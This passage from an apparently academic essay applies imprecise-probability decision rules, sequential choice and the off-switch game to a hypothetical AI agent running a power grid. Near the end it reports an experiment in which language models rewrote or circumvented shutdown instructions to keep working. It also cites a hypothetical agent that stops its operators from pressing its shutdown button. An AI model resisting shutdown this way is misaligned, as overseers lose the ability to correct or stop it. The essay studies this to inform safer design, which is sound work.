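The reply that permission is not instruction relies on Bradley's weak reading, on which the rule only endorses rejections. On that reading, the rule is not advice to toss a coin, or to choose A from one list and O from another. One objection does not apply to the remaining actions individually, but a combination of them can still be open to a further objection. Levi similarly says of single choices that choosing an E-admissible option does not commit the agent to judging it optimal under every admitted weighting, or under a uniquely correct one.

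The reply answers the charge of self-contradiction, though Pettigrew and colleagues don't make that charge against these two rules. It doesn't help the designer, who needs the program to choose one action. If she follows their advice, she picks a q between 0.2 and 0.7 and uses it everywhere. With q = 0.5 the agent chooses A over B, and with q = 0.6 it chooses B. She no longer has to set a pessimism weight, but she has to set the probability that the credal set was meant to leave open.

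A defender might say instead that when several actions are permissible, the agent should gather more evidence or consult an expert. Pettigrew and colleagues ask why those options were not already on the list of actions. If the grid agent's list included "ask an engineer", that option would need a value under each hypothesis, and both rules could then reject it.

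## Sequences of choices

Most agents make a series of choices, and choices that are each permissible can add up to a needless loss. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the best-known example. Someone offers an agent two bets in quick succession on a claim H, such as rain tomorrow.

- Bet 1 loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet 2 wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

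The agent knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing about H in between. It admits every probability p of H from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet 1 is worth 15 − 25p, so refusing it is best when p is at least 0.6. Bet 2 is worth 25p − 10, so refusing it is best when p is at most 0.4. The range includes values of both kinds, so E-admissibility and maximality permit each refusal, even though no single p makes both refusals best. But an agent that refuses both bets gets nothing, whereas taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

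Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have precise probabilities. He thinks a rule that allows both refusals is too permissive. A stricter rule could price every bet using the midpoint of the probability range, but then a ticket paying $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45. He argues that it would be strange for the evidence to fix a price when it doesn't fix a probability. He admits that he has no further argument against someone who thinks it rational to refuse both bets, and only asks readers to imagine the case vividly.

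Maximin avoids the problem, as Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* after first claiming otherwise. If the agent takes bet 1, it will also take bet 2, because a sure $5 is better than a bet that may be worth −$5. If it refuses bet 1, it will also refuse bet 2, because bet 2 may be worth −$7.50. The agent foresees this and takes bet 1. Elga adds that maximin is still flawed because it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

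Under the other two rules, even an agent with foresight may refuse both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, supposes that the agent knows its own credal set, remembers its choices and is certain that it will choose permissibly later. It still doesn't know which permissible action it will choose. Suppose it gives itself an even chance of taking bet 2, whatever it does about bet 1. Bet 2 then adds the same amount to the expected value of taking bet 1 as to that of refusing it, so refusing bet 1 is still best at p = 0.8, and refusing bet 2 is still permissible afterwards.

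### Judging whole plans

One reply is to apply the rules once, to plans that cover both bets.

| Plan | Payoff if H | Payoff otherwise | Expected value | Where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 only | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Bet 2 only | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | nowhere |

Both rules now reject the plan of refusing both bets, because taking both is worth $5 more under every weighting. They permit the other three plans, so the agent avoids the loss without adopting a precise probability.

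But the agent never chooses among these four plans. As Chandler points out, it first chooses only whether to take bet 1, and by the time it considers bet 2, two of the plans are no longer available. He adds that being able to bind oneself to a sequence of choices is convenient but cannot be a requirement of rationality. He uses this point to defend imprecise probabilities, since the ban on choosing a dominated option then does not by itself forbid the two refusals. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

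Even if they are right about rationality, a designer still has a practical problem. An agent that adopts the plan "bet 2 only" and refuses bet 1 may then refuse bet 2 as well, if it applies either rule to that bet alone.

### Keeping to the plan

The agent could instead have to follow its earlier plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused bet 1 and now faces bet 2, and in another she faces only bet 2. The possible gains and losses from bet 2 are the same in both situations, and so are her beliefs. Elga argues that rationality therefore cannot require her to take the bet in one situation and permit her to refuse it in the other. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, having made a plan gives her no reason to follow it.

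He makes the same objection to the view that each refusal is rational but the sequence is not. On that view, too, Sally's past choice changes what she must do now, although it makes no difference to anything she cares about.

Defenders of resolute choice reply that people who keep their plans sometimes satisfy their desires better than people who don't. Whether or not this answers Elga, a designer, who cares about the agent's total winnings, can store the plan and make the program follow it. The drawback is that two copies of the program with the same evidence and options may have to act differently because their histories differ, so an overseer who sees only the current situation can't tell which actions are permissible.

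Another proposal is that choosing an action removes the weightings that don't support it. Refusing bet 1 would narrow the range to 0.6–0.8, and the agent would then have to take bet 2. Elga replies that, under this proposal, a person who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho. This objection is convincing because choosing clothes gives no evidence about the weather. An agent that narrowed its range in this way would also mislead its overseers about how much it knew.

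### Remembering past picks

Suppose the grid agent, with q from 0.2 to 0.7, has chosen to loosen a few thresholds (B). It can switch to loosening every threshold (A), and later switch back, losing 0.1 points. Each switch is permissible by itself, because A does better than B for some values of q in the range, and B minus 0.1 does better than A for others. But the agent ends up with B minus 0.1, which is worse than B for every value of q. An agent that applies the rules to each choice separately could repeat this a thousand times and lose 100 points. It can avoid this mistake by keeping its credal set unchanged and remembering which alternatives it gave up.

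John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents* that an agent must maximise a utility function to avoid such losses. Gustafsson (2022) similarly holds that such examples, known as money pumps, can be used to defend every axiom of expected utility theory. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) disputes the claim that agents with incomplete preferences must suffer these losses. His work was motivated by Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down, which relies on the system having no preference between certain outcomes.

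Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule that Richard Bradley proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The rule rejects any option that is worse than another, and then any option that the agent ranks equal to a rejected one. Petersen adds that, among the plans that are still open and acceptable, the agent avoids any that was worse than an alternative at an earlier stage. The grid agent may therefore switch to A, but it may not then switch back and end with B minus 0.1, because keeping B was better.

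Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, provided it knows what choices may lie ahead. The agent can work backwards from the last choice or make a new plan at each step, though the second method also requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen assumes precise beliefs about the world and incomplete preferences. These assumptions suit an agent that can predict the effects of its actions but allows several weightings of the value hypotheses, since each weighting then amounts to one way of valuing outcomes.

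A series of choices can narrow the range of weightings that such an agent acts on. On Elga's bets, an agent that refuses bet 1 must take bet 2, so it behaves as if p were at least 0.6. More choices narrow the range further. Suppose the grid agent faces a series of choices between a bold and a cautious action. In each choice, the cautious action becomes better once q passes a switching point, which differs from choice to choice. The stakes are equal, meaning that the bold action's advantage falls at the same rate in every choice as q rises. If the agent acts boldly where the switching point is 0.4 and cautiously where it is 0.5, doing the reverse would be better by the same amount under every weighting. Its picks must therefore all fit some shared q. If each new choice has its switching point in the middle of the remaining range, ten picks reduce 0.2–0.7 to a range less than 0.0005 wide.

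So an agent that remembers enough varied choices acts almost as if it had a single weighting, and its early picks determine which one. If it made those picks by tossing a coin, the weighting that the engineers declined to set was settled at random. When the stakes differ, maximality may still permit picks that no single value of q supports.

Petersen rejects the idea that this amounts to completing the agent's preferences. He gives the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but both destinations were permissible at the start. In the comments, Wentworth objects that the rule merely moves the completion to the first step. An agent might pick a plan in which its shutdown button stays unpressed, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal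 relies on several plans being permissible at the outset, but needs further conditions to prevent interference with the button. Wentworth's description is more useful for predicting what the agent will do after it has picked a plan.

Unexpected choices weaken the protection. Petersen extends his rule to them by forbidding the agent to pick something if it knew that it could have had something better. The extended rule ignores any new options that the agent would have had if it had chosen differently earlier. If bet 2 comes as a surprise after the agent has refused bet 1, the agent never knew that it could have had a sure $5, so it may refuse bet 2 as well. An agent with one precise probability would still take at least one of the bets.

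Petersen also proves a limit on how far unexpected choices can complete an agent's preferences. The choice between options stays open if no two of them are comparable and nothing the agent has encountered is better than any of them. His count of how many such options must remain assumes that if A is comparable with S, and S with B, then A is comparable with B. This assumption fails for the grid agent if S destroys the control software and is worth −10 under both hypotheses, because S is worse than both A and B, but A and B are not comparable with each other.

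### Working backwards through a decision tree

Listing every plan soon becomes impractical. An agent that makes n choices in a row, with at least two actions each time, has at least 2ⁿ plans, which is over a million for 20 choices. The usual remedy is backward induction, in which the agent solves the last choices first, discards the actions its choice rule excludes, and works back to the start. An expected-value maximiser can replace each solved choice with a single number, but an agent using a set-valued rule has to carry back every surviving sub-plan.

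Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, prove that this method finds exactly the plans that E-admissibility and maximality would permit if all plans were compared at once. They assume that the credal set is closed and convex and gives every state a positive probability. They mention that De Cooman and Troffaes had presented a similar idea for dynamic programming, the general method of solving long problems in stages. That work concerned uncertain gains, so it applies to an agent that knows what its actions will do but not what the results are worth.

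The main requirement is that a sub-plan rejected at a later choice must stay rejected when it becomes part of a longer plan. Maximality meets this requirement because, if two plans differ only after some event, the difference in their expected values is the probability of that event times the difference in their sub-plans' expected values. So if one sub-plan is better under every weighting, the plan that contains it is too. E-admissibility meets the requirement because backward induction works for each weighting separately.

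Interval dominance fails because it compares ranges rather than differences. In an example from Huntley and Troffaes, sub-plan X is worth exactly 1 and sub-plan Y between 2 and 3, so the rule rejects X. Now suppose the agent has only a one-half chance of reaching this choice and otherwise gets something worth between 1 and 3. The plan with X is then worth between 1 and 2, and the plan with Y between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so the rule no longer rejects X. Interval dominance is still useful as a quick filter, because backward induction with it never removes a maximal plan.

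Maximin fails more seriously. The following example simplifies one that Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010) adapt from Seidenfeld in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*. The agent sees a fair coin land and then chooses among F, G and C, with p between 0.25 and 0.75. Maximin selects C, which is worth 0.4, whichever way the coin landed. But a plan to choose F after heads and G after tails is worth 0.5 under every p. Backward induction cannot produce this plan because it has already discarded F and G.

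After the coin lands, maximality permits all three options. It rules out the plan of always choosing C only if the agent compares whole plans at the start. An agent that forgets its plan and applies maximality again after the toss may still choose C. So although backward induction finds the permissible plans, the agent still has to follow one of them.

### How the cost grows

*Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) gives algorithms for all these rules, and the 2010 paper develops them further. At each choice, the algorithms evaluate every surviving sub-plan with the same kinds of test used for single actions.

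The number of sub-plans is the main obstacle. If a chance event leads to three later choices, each with two surviving sub-plans, the agent must consider eight combinations. Suppose every choice has two actions, each action has two possible outcomes, and each outcome leads to another choice. If the rule discards nothing, the number of sub-plans grows as follows.

| Choices in a row | Sub-plans to compare at the first choice |
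|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 32,768 |
| 5 | more than 2 billion |

Maximality compares plans in pairs, so with only four choices in a row it could need over a billion comparisons at the first choice. Maximin keeps one sub-plan at each later choice, so it compares only two plans at the first, but it may discard the best plan along the way. Under the set-valued rules, backward induction saves work only when the credal set is narrow enough for the rules to reject some sub-plans.

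Each comparison can also be hard, because when the probabilities of several successive events are uncertain, a plan's value contains products of unknown numbers and ordinary linear programming doesn't apply directly. Kikuti and colleagues show how to use linear programming when the bounds on each event's probability don't depend on the probabilities of the others. The difficulty doesn't arise if only the objective is uncertain, because a plan's expected value is then a weighted sum of its values under the hypotheses about the objective.

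### Single actions or whole policies

An AI agent that takes thousands of steps can't compare every policy (a complete plan for what to do in each situation). Applying the rules to each action separately takes much less computation, but it permits more. Suppose the grid agent manages 1,000 separate networks and must choose A or B for each. On every network, B overtakes A at a different q within the admitted range. If the agent considers each network separately, both actions are permissible on all of them, which allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. E-admissibility permits only 1,001 of these when applied to the whole policy. Each one uses B on the networks where B overtakes A below some cutoff value of q, and A on the others. The agent can find them by sorting the networks by the q where B overtakes A, but only because the networks don't affect one another and there are just two hypotheses.

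Under maximality, the change can also remove a compromise from the permissible set. When q ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, maximality permits the version of B worth 3 if the proxy is right and −2 if it misses a harm, provided there is a single network. Now suppose there are three identical networks whose values add up.

| Policy | Total if the proxy is right | Total if it misses a harm | Expected total |
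|---|---|---|---|
| B on all three | 9 | −6 | 9 − 15q |
| A on one, nothing on the other two | 10 | −6 | 10 − 16q |

The second policy is better under every admitted weighting, so maximality rejects choosing B on all three networks. Earlier, a cautious designer could keep the compromise because only a lottery beat it, and her agent could not use one. With several networks, the agent can get the lottery's effect by treating the networks differently.

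The result depends on adding the values across networks. The second policy puts all of the loss of 6 on one network, while the first spreads it evenly. If one large blackout is worse than three small ones, the totals in the table are wrong and the compromise may be permissible again. A designer who applies maximality to one network at a time doesn't have to value combined losses, but she permits policies that are worse under every weighting when the losses do add up. She has to decide how many steps to judge together, because the credal set and the values for a single network don't determine this.

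## Falling back on a default action

A designer can also fix one action in advance and have the agent fall back on it whenever the rule leaves several actions open.

### Doing nothing when several actions are permissible

The simplest default is inaction. When q could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, both rules permit A and B, so the grid agent falls back on doing nothing (O), even though both rules forbid it. B is worth between 0.2 and 2.2 points more than O, depending on q, so the agent gives up at least 0.2 points because it can't tell whether A is better than B.

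This default also makes the agent's choices erratic. If the agent could choose only between B and O, it would choose B. Adding A makes two actions permissible, so the agent switches to O. If the engineers raise the upper end of the range from 0.58 to 0.59, the agent goes from loosening every threshold to doing nothing.

When actions vary continuously, the agent stays idle until the range of admitted values shrinks to a single number. In the earlier example where the agent chooses how hard to push, the best effort is 1/q, so any two admitted values of q make two different efforts permissible.

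One repair is to use the default only when the rule permits it. When q ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, O is permissible and the agent may do nothing. When q ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, O is not permissible, so the agent needs a second default. The engineers could write an ordered list: do nothing if the rule permits it, otherwise loosen a few thresholds, otherwise loosen them all. With this list, the agent chooses B. This works on the grid, but someone has to rank every action by caution, and it isn't obvious how to do that for a coding agent with thousands of possible edits.

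### Bewley's inertia rule

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), Truman Bewley proposes a different default, the status quo. A decision-maker prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability distribution in her set, and she leaves the status quo only for an option she prefers to it. Bewley calls this inertia. He also requires her final choice to be maximal. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) suggests that the rule suits a choice between an established medical treatment and a new one.

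For the grid agent with q from 0.2 to 0.7, the result depends on what it is already doing.

| Status quo | Actions better under every weighting | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| O (do nothing) | B | B |
| B (loosen a few lines) | none | B |
| A (loosen everywhere) | none | A |

From O, the agent can move to B, which is always worth at least 0.2, but not to A, which is worth −1.2 at q = 0.7. If it has already loosened every threshold, it stays with A, because A is worth 4.6 points more than B at q = 0.2. Two agents with the same values and the same credal set therefore run the grid differently because they started with different actions. Bewley accepts this consequence, holding that people with the same preferences can settle on different choices without either wanting to switch to the other's.

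Falling back on the status quo doesn't always determine a choice either. If q ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, A and B are both better than O under every weighting, but neither is better than the other under all of them. If the engineers unexpectedly offer A and B one at a time, the agent keeps whichever it gets first.

Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it, and says that choosing an option incomparable with the status quo would be equally rational. Inertia prevents the losing cycle in which an agent switches from B to A and then pays to switch back, because an agent that starts at B never makes the first switch. The agent only has to remember its current position. But if it considers Elga's two bets one at a time, it refuses both and forgoes the sure $5 from accepting both. It avoids this loss only if it foresees both offers and applies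 the maximality requirement to whole plans.

The status quo, for Bewley, is the plan already under way, so rejecting a new option means carrying on as planned. He gives three versions of the assumption:

- The decision-maker had given the new option zero probability, and changes her plan only if the new plan is better under every distribution.
- She anticipates new options, but uses one only if leaving it out would make her plan worse under every distribution. Bewley proves that a maximal plan of this kind exists when the new choices are independent of her other affairs.
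- She can't plan for everything, so she works with approximate plans and changes them only for a clear improvement.

The third version is the most realistic for an AI agent, but Bewley shows that it can go wrong. In his example, a borrower decides how much to spend now and ignores a small chance that someone will later offer her insurance against a low income. When the offer comes, inertia leads her to decline, because she would buy only if buying were better under every admitted probability, and it isn't. Yet a plan to borrow slightly more and buy insurance if offered would have been better from the start under every admitted probability, however small the chance of an offer.

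Inertia can also preserve the effect of a mistake after the engineers have corrected it. Suppose an audit narrows the range to 0.2–0.5. A is then at least one point better than B across that range, so an agent doing B switches to A. If the engineers later find that the audit was flawed and restore the range to 0.2–0.7, the agent stays with A.

### Using a fixed baseline

Dependence on the starting point is useful if the engineers choose the starting point. Suppose the agent must always compare its options with O, the grid as the engineers left it, and may take only a maximal action that is better than O under every admitted weighting. Both rules on their own permit option D (disabling the protective shutdowns), but this requirement excludes it because D is worth far less than O at q = 0.7.

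The baseline also limits how hard the agent can push its proxy. An effort of x is worth x − qx²/2, which is positive for every q up to 0.5 only if x is below 4. Lowering the bottom of the range of q raises the highest effort permitted under the two rules alone, but it doesn't change this limit. The engineers can therefore include the opinion that the proxy is almost certainly fine without permitting efforts of 4 or more.

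This makes the agent safer and is less restrictive than maximin, which would always choose an effort of 2. But the safety gain depends on the baseline being O. If the shutdowns were already disabled and the agent treated that as its status quo, it would leave them disabled, because D is worth 17.8 points more than B at q = 0.2.

### Preferring the certain option

A default could instead favour whichever option has a value that is known for certain. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) show in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that this tie-breaker leads to maximin.

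"Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model" describes a decision-maker with two rankings. The objectively rational ranking contains the preferences she can convince others are right, and it may leave some pairs of options unranked. The subjectively rational ranking contains the preferences nobody can convince her are wrong. It covers every pair of options, because eventually she has to choose.

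Under standard axioms, the objective ranking works by unanimity, much like Bewley's preferences. Option f is objectively at least as good as option g exactly when f's expected value is at least as high as g's under every distribution in a closed, convex set. Two further axioms connect this ranking to the subjective one.

- **Consistency:** if f is objectively at least as good as g, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.
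- **Caution:** if f has a certain value and g is not objectively at least as good as f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

Given standard conditions on each ranking separately, Gilboa and colleagues prove that Consistency and Caution both hold if and only if the subjective ranking is maximin over the same set of distributions. They also consider Default to Certainty, a stronger form of Caution that ranks the certain option strictly higher. If it replaces Caution, the result follows as long as the subjective ranking is complete, transitive and continuous.

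The grid example can illustrate the proof of the second version. Continuity and the two linking axioms ensure that the agent ranks each action equal to some sure value. Let s be this value for action B, whose lowest expected value is 0.2.

1. If s were above 0.2, B would be worth less than s under some admitted weighting. Default to Certainty would then rank s strictly above B, so the two could not be equal.
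2. If s were below 0.2, Consistency would rank B at least as high as a sure 0.2, which is better than s. Again the two could not be equal.
3. So s is 0.2.

The same steps give −1.2 for A, and O is certain to yield zero. The final ranking is B, O, A, as under maximin. A designer who tells the agent to prefer the certain option whenever the weightings disagree therefore sets the pessimism weight to 1. If we picture a credal set as a committee, as *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) does, the member most pessimistic about an uncertain option determines its rank.

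Gilboa and colleagues call Caution much more demanding than Consistency, and acknowledge that many people consider worst-case evaluation unreasonable. Without Caution, the final ranking can be maximin over a smaller set of probabilities than the one used for the objective ranking, but someone has to choose that smaller set. If it runs from q = 0.2 to q = 0.5, for example, the grid agent would choose A.

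Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, replace Caution with a weaker axiom. Under this axiom, the agent must prefer one option to another if it has both more security and more potential, judged by objective comparisons with sure values. The agent then ranks actions by a Hurwicz score, which is a weighted average of each action's lowest and highest expected values. B is more secure than A (0.2 against −1.2), but A has more potential (6.8 against 2.2), so the axiom doesn't rank them. The agent chooses A if the pessimism weight, which is the weight on the lowest value, is below about 0.77, and B if it is above.

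Another way to complete the ranking is to treat disagreement as a tie. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes "justifiable" preferences, under which f counts as at least as good as g if it is at least as good under at least one distribution. These preferences compare every pair of options, but they aren't transitive. On the grid, A ties with both B and O, yet B is strictly better than O. Maximality permits exactly the actions that count as at least as good as each rival in this sense, so it can't provide a ranking by itself.

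Caution also has a smaller drawback. If loosening a few lines were worth 0.2 points less under both hypotheses, its expected value would be zero at q = 0.7 and positive everywhere else in the range, but maximin would still rank it equal to doing nothing. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) points out that no rule can satisfy Caution and continuity while preserving every strict objective preference, so a designer has to give up one of the three.

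### Choosing a safe default for an AI agent

Gilboa and colleagues' result protects options whose value is certain, and the value of inaction on the grid is certain only because the example sets O to zero under both hypotheses. Suppose a storm is coming, and unnecessary protective shutdowns would cut power to a hospital. Doing nothing is then worth −5 if the proxy is right and still zero if it misses a harm. O's expected value is −4 at q = 0.2 and −1.5 at q = 0.7. A and B are both better than O under every admitted weighting, and maximin ranks B first, A second and O last, so an agent that does nothing when in doubt would choose the worst of the three actions.

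Stopping halfway can be even worse. Suppose the agent starts to have doubts after loosening the thresholds on half the network, and neighbouring lines now trip in the wrong order. The values are again invented.

| Action | Value if the proxy is right | Value if it misses a harm | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Restore the old thresholds | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Finish the job | 10 | −6 | −1.2 |

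An agent that stops when in doubt gets −8, the worst result under every admitted weighting. Under Bewley's rule, the plan under way is the status quo, and restoring the thresholds is better only near the top of the range, so the agent finishes the plan. An agent using maximin restores the thresholds. A designer therefore has to define "default" for each stage of a task, and should have the agent resolve its doubts before it changes anything it can't easily undo.

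Defaults can also make an agent useless. Across 1,000 separate networks with the grid's original values, an agent that always did nothing would score between 200 and 2,200 points less than one that always chose B, assuming the values add up. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic criticizes refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and checking in more than necessary on simple tasks. It also objects to an agent completing a watered-down version of a task without saying why, which the grid agent would do if it quietly chose B. But Anthropic also tells Claude not to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks it to. This suggests that a default should depend on what the agent could damage, and that the agent should report when it has used one.

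A default action helps only if the agent carries it out. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that starting the next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models rewrote or circumvented the shutdown instruction and continued working. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence. The rates may have changed since these 2025 models, but the experiment is a reason to enforce a default outside the model where possible.

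Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a human's shutdown instruction lexical priority, meaning that no gain on any task can compensate for ignoring it. This is reasonable for an instruction that a person has to give, but it would not work for inaction in general, because an agent that gave inaction priority over every task would never do anything.

### Why use a default at all?

The best argument for a default is that people can understand and check it. A utility company can publish the rule that its agent leaves the grid alone unless a change is better under every admitted weighting. Operators then know what to expect when the evidence is unclear, and an auditor can check each change from its smallest advantage over the baseline under any of those weightings.

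A pessimism weight is harder to audit from the agent's behaviour. Frick and colleagues show that choices alone usually can't separate the weight from the set of distributions. By their formula, an agent that uses maximin with q from 0.2 to 0.7 makes the same choices as one with a pessimism weight of 0.8 and q from about 0.03 to 0.87. They can identify both the weight and the set if they also know which comparisons the agent regards as uncontroversial. An agent that uses a default could log those comparisons, since it needs them to decide whether to leave the default.

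Bewley gives two further reasons to favour simple rules. When probabilities are very uncertain, simple plans are often maximal, because few alternatives are better under every distribution. He suggests this is why some shops price goods by adding a fixed mark-up. He also argues that a commonly recognised formula can make bargaining easier when two sides honestly disagree and no outsider can say who is right. Engineers who disagree about q may similarly find it easier to agree on the existing grid as the baseline than on a pessimism weight, although this favours those who already preferred to leave the grid alone.

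## Deferring to a human

A designer who doesn't trust a fixed default can have the agent ask a person instead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument that an agent unsure of its objective should want to ask.

### The off-switch game

A robot has a plan that would be worth U to a human, where U may be positive or negative. The robot can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it continue or switch it off. The robot wants what the human wants but doesn't know U. The human knows U, although she couldn't have written her preferences down in advance.

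A rational human approves the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth U or zero, whichever is larger. That is never less than the robot would get by acting or by stopping. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either under any probability distribution over U, and strictly better if the distribution gives some probability to positive values and some to negative ones. The robot in the paper has a single distribution, but because the result holds for any distribution, waiting is also a best option under every distribution in an agent's credal set.

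Suppose the grid agent can loosen every threshold (A), do nothing (O), or ask an engineer who knows which hypothesis is true. She approves A if the proxy is right and stops it if the proxy misses a harm, so asking is worth 10 − 10q. This is 6q more than A and 10 − 10q more than O. If q is between 0.2 and 0.7, asking is better than A by at least 1.2 points and better than O by at least 3, so the agent can choose it without a pessimism weight or a default.

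The argument works only if the human's answer depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and stopping, which is never higher than the larger of the two.

### When asking has a cost

Engineers' time isn't free, and delays can be expensive. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the game's main results hold only if human feedback is free. If asking subtracts c points and the agent can again loosen just a few lines (B), asking is worth 10 − 10q − c.

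| Cost c | E-admissibility permits | Maximality permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | asking | asking |
| 2 | A, asking | A, asking |
| 3 | A, B, asking | A, B, asking |
| 4 | A, B | A, B, asking |
| 5 | A, B | A, B |

Asking beats A by 6q − c, which is smallest at q = 0.2, so both rules exclude A only if c is below 1.2. Asking beats B by 7 − 6q − c, which is smallest at q = 0.7, so both rules exclude B only if c is below 2.8. Asking does best against the better of A and B at q = 7/12, where A and B tie. It is at least as good as both there if c is no more than 3.5, and E-admissibility excludes it if c is higher. Maximality permits asking until c exceeds 4.2, when A is better at every q in the range.

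Asking is therefore a compromise action when it lowers the payoff by 4. It is then worth 6 if the proxy is right and −4 if the proxy misses a harm, while a coin toss between A and B is worth half a point more in each case (6.5 and −3.5). As with other compromise actions, maximality is the better rule if the agent can't use a lottery.

Neither rule implies that an agent should ask whenever several actions are permissible. Using that policy instead of this calculation can make the agent ask when it shouldn't, or not ask when it should. If asking deducts 5 points, the rule leaves A and B, so the agent asks, although A is better than asking by between 0.8 and 3.8 points. If the range of q is 0.2–0.5 and asking deducts 1 point, A is the only permissible action among A, B and O, so the agent doesn't ask, although asking is better than A by between 0.2 and 2 points. The decision to ask should depend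 on whether an answer could improve the choice by more than the points lost by asking, and the number of permissible actions doesn't measure that.

So the agent needs a value for c. This number is easier to base on evidence than a pessimism weight, because the company can find out what an hour of an engineer's time costs, but somebody still has to convert that hour into the units in which A is worth 10 and −6. If c rises from 1.1 to 1.3, the agent no longer has to ask and may loosen every threshold on its own. The result also depends on the lowest admitted q, since asking excludes A only if c is below six times that value. If the engineers admit q = 0.05, c = 0.3 is enough to let the agent act alone.

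Benavoli and colleagues advise a human who values her supervisory role not to penalise the robot for sending messages. In effect, this sets c to zero in the robot's calculations, regardless of how many points asking really loses. The grid agent would then ask about every network. If each question really lost 5 points and the agent managed 1,000 networks, it would do at least 800 points worse than if it chose A everywhere, assuming that values add across networks. Oversight may be worth that loss, but the loss results from the designer's choice not to penalise messages.

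Whether the agent may ask also depends on whether the credal set includes mixtures. Suppose the agent admits only q = 0 and q = 1. At q = 0 it is certain that A is right, and at q = 1 it is certain that O is right, so in both cases it would learn nothing from an answer. E-admissibility therefore forbids asking if it loses the agent even a fraction of a point, while maximality permits asking for a loss of up to 6 points. Benavoli and colleagues similarly prove that a robot that knows the human's preferences exactly never defers if sending messages reduces its utility at all, even when the human is rational.

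### People who make mistakes

A car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. To model less extreme cases, they suppose that the human makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. She approves a plan worth U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her answers approach a coin toss.

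If the engineer on the grid has β = 4, free asking is still better than A and B for every q from 0.2 to 0.7. At β = 5, she approves A about 88% of the time if the proxy is right and 23% of the time if it misses a harm. Asking is then slightly worse than A at q = 0.2, so the agent may bypass her. The difference between these two engineers would be hard to measure.

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of waiting over the better of acting and stopping:

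σ² × (average rate at which approval rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

Here μ is the mean of the robot's beliefs and σ is the standard deviation. For a given responsiveness and chance of being overruled, more uncertainty favours waiting, while a mean further from zero favours acting alone. But a designer can't just maximise the robot's uncertainty. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain will ask so often that it is little use.

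Widening the credal set, by contrast, can make asking optional. With a rational engineer, and if asking lowers the payoff by 1, the range 0.2–0.7 makes asking the only permissible choice. Widening the range to 0.1–0.7 also permits A, because at q = 0.1 A is worth 8.4 and asking is worth only 8. A designer who widens the range to make the agent humbler may therefore free it from having to ask.

Benavoli and colleagues, building on a conference paper from earlier in 2025, study how a robot learns what the human wants. They treat the interaction as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to another. The human's message is a set of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to form a probability distribution over her possible utility functions, and then implements a new option, keeps the existing one or defers to her. If the human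 is rational and messages are free, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes random errors and the robot ignores its own uncertainty, deferring is never optimal. If she makes random errors and the robot takes its uncertainty into account, whether deferring is optimal depends on how large her errors and its uncertainty are.

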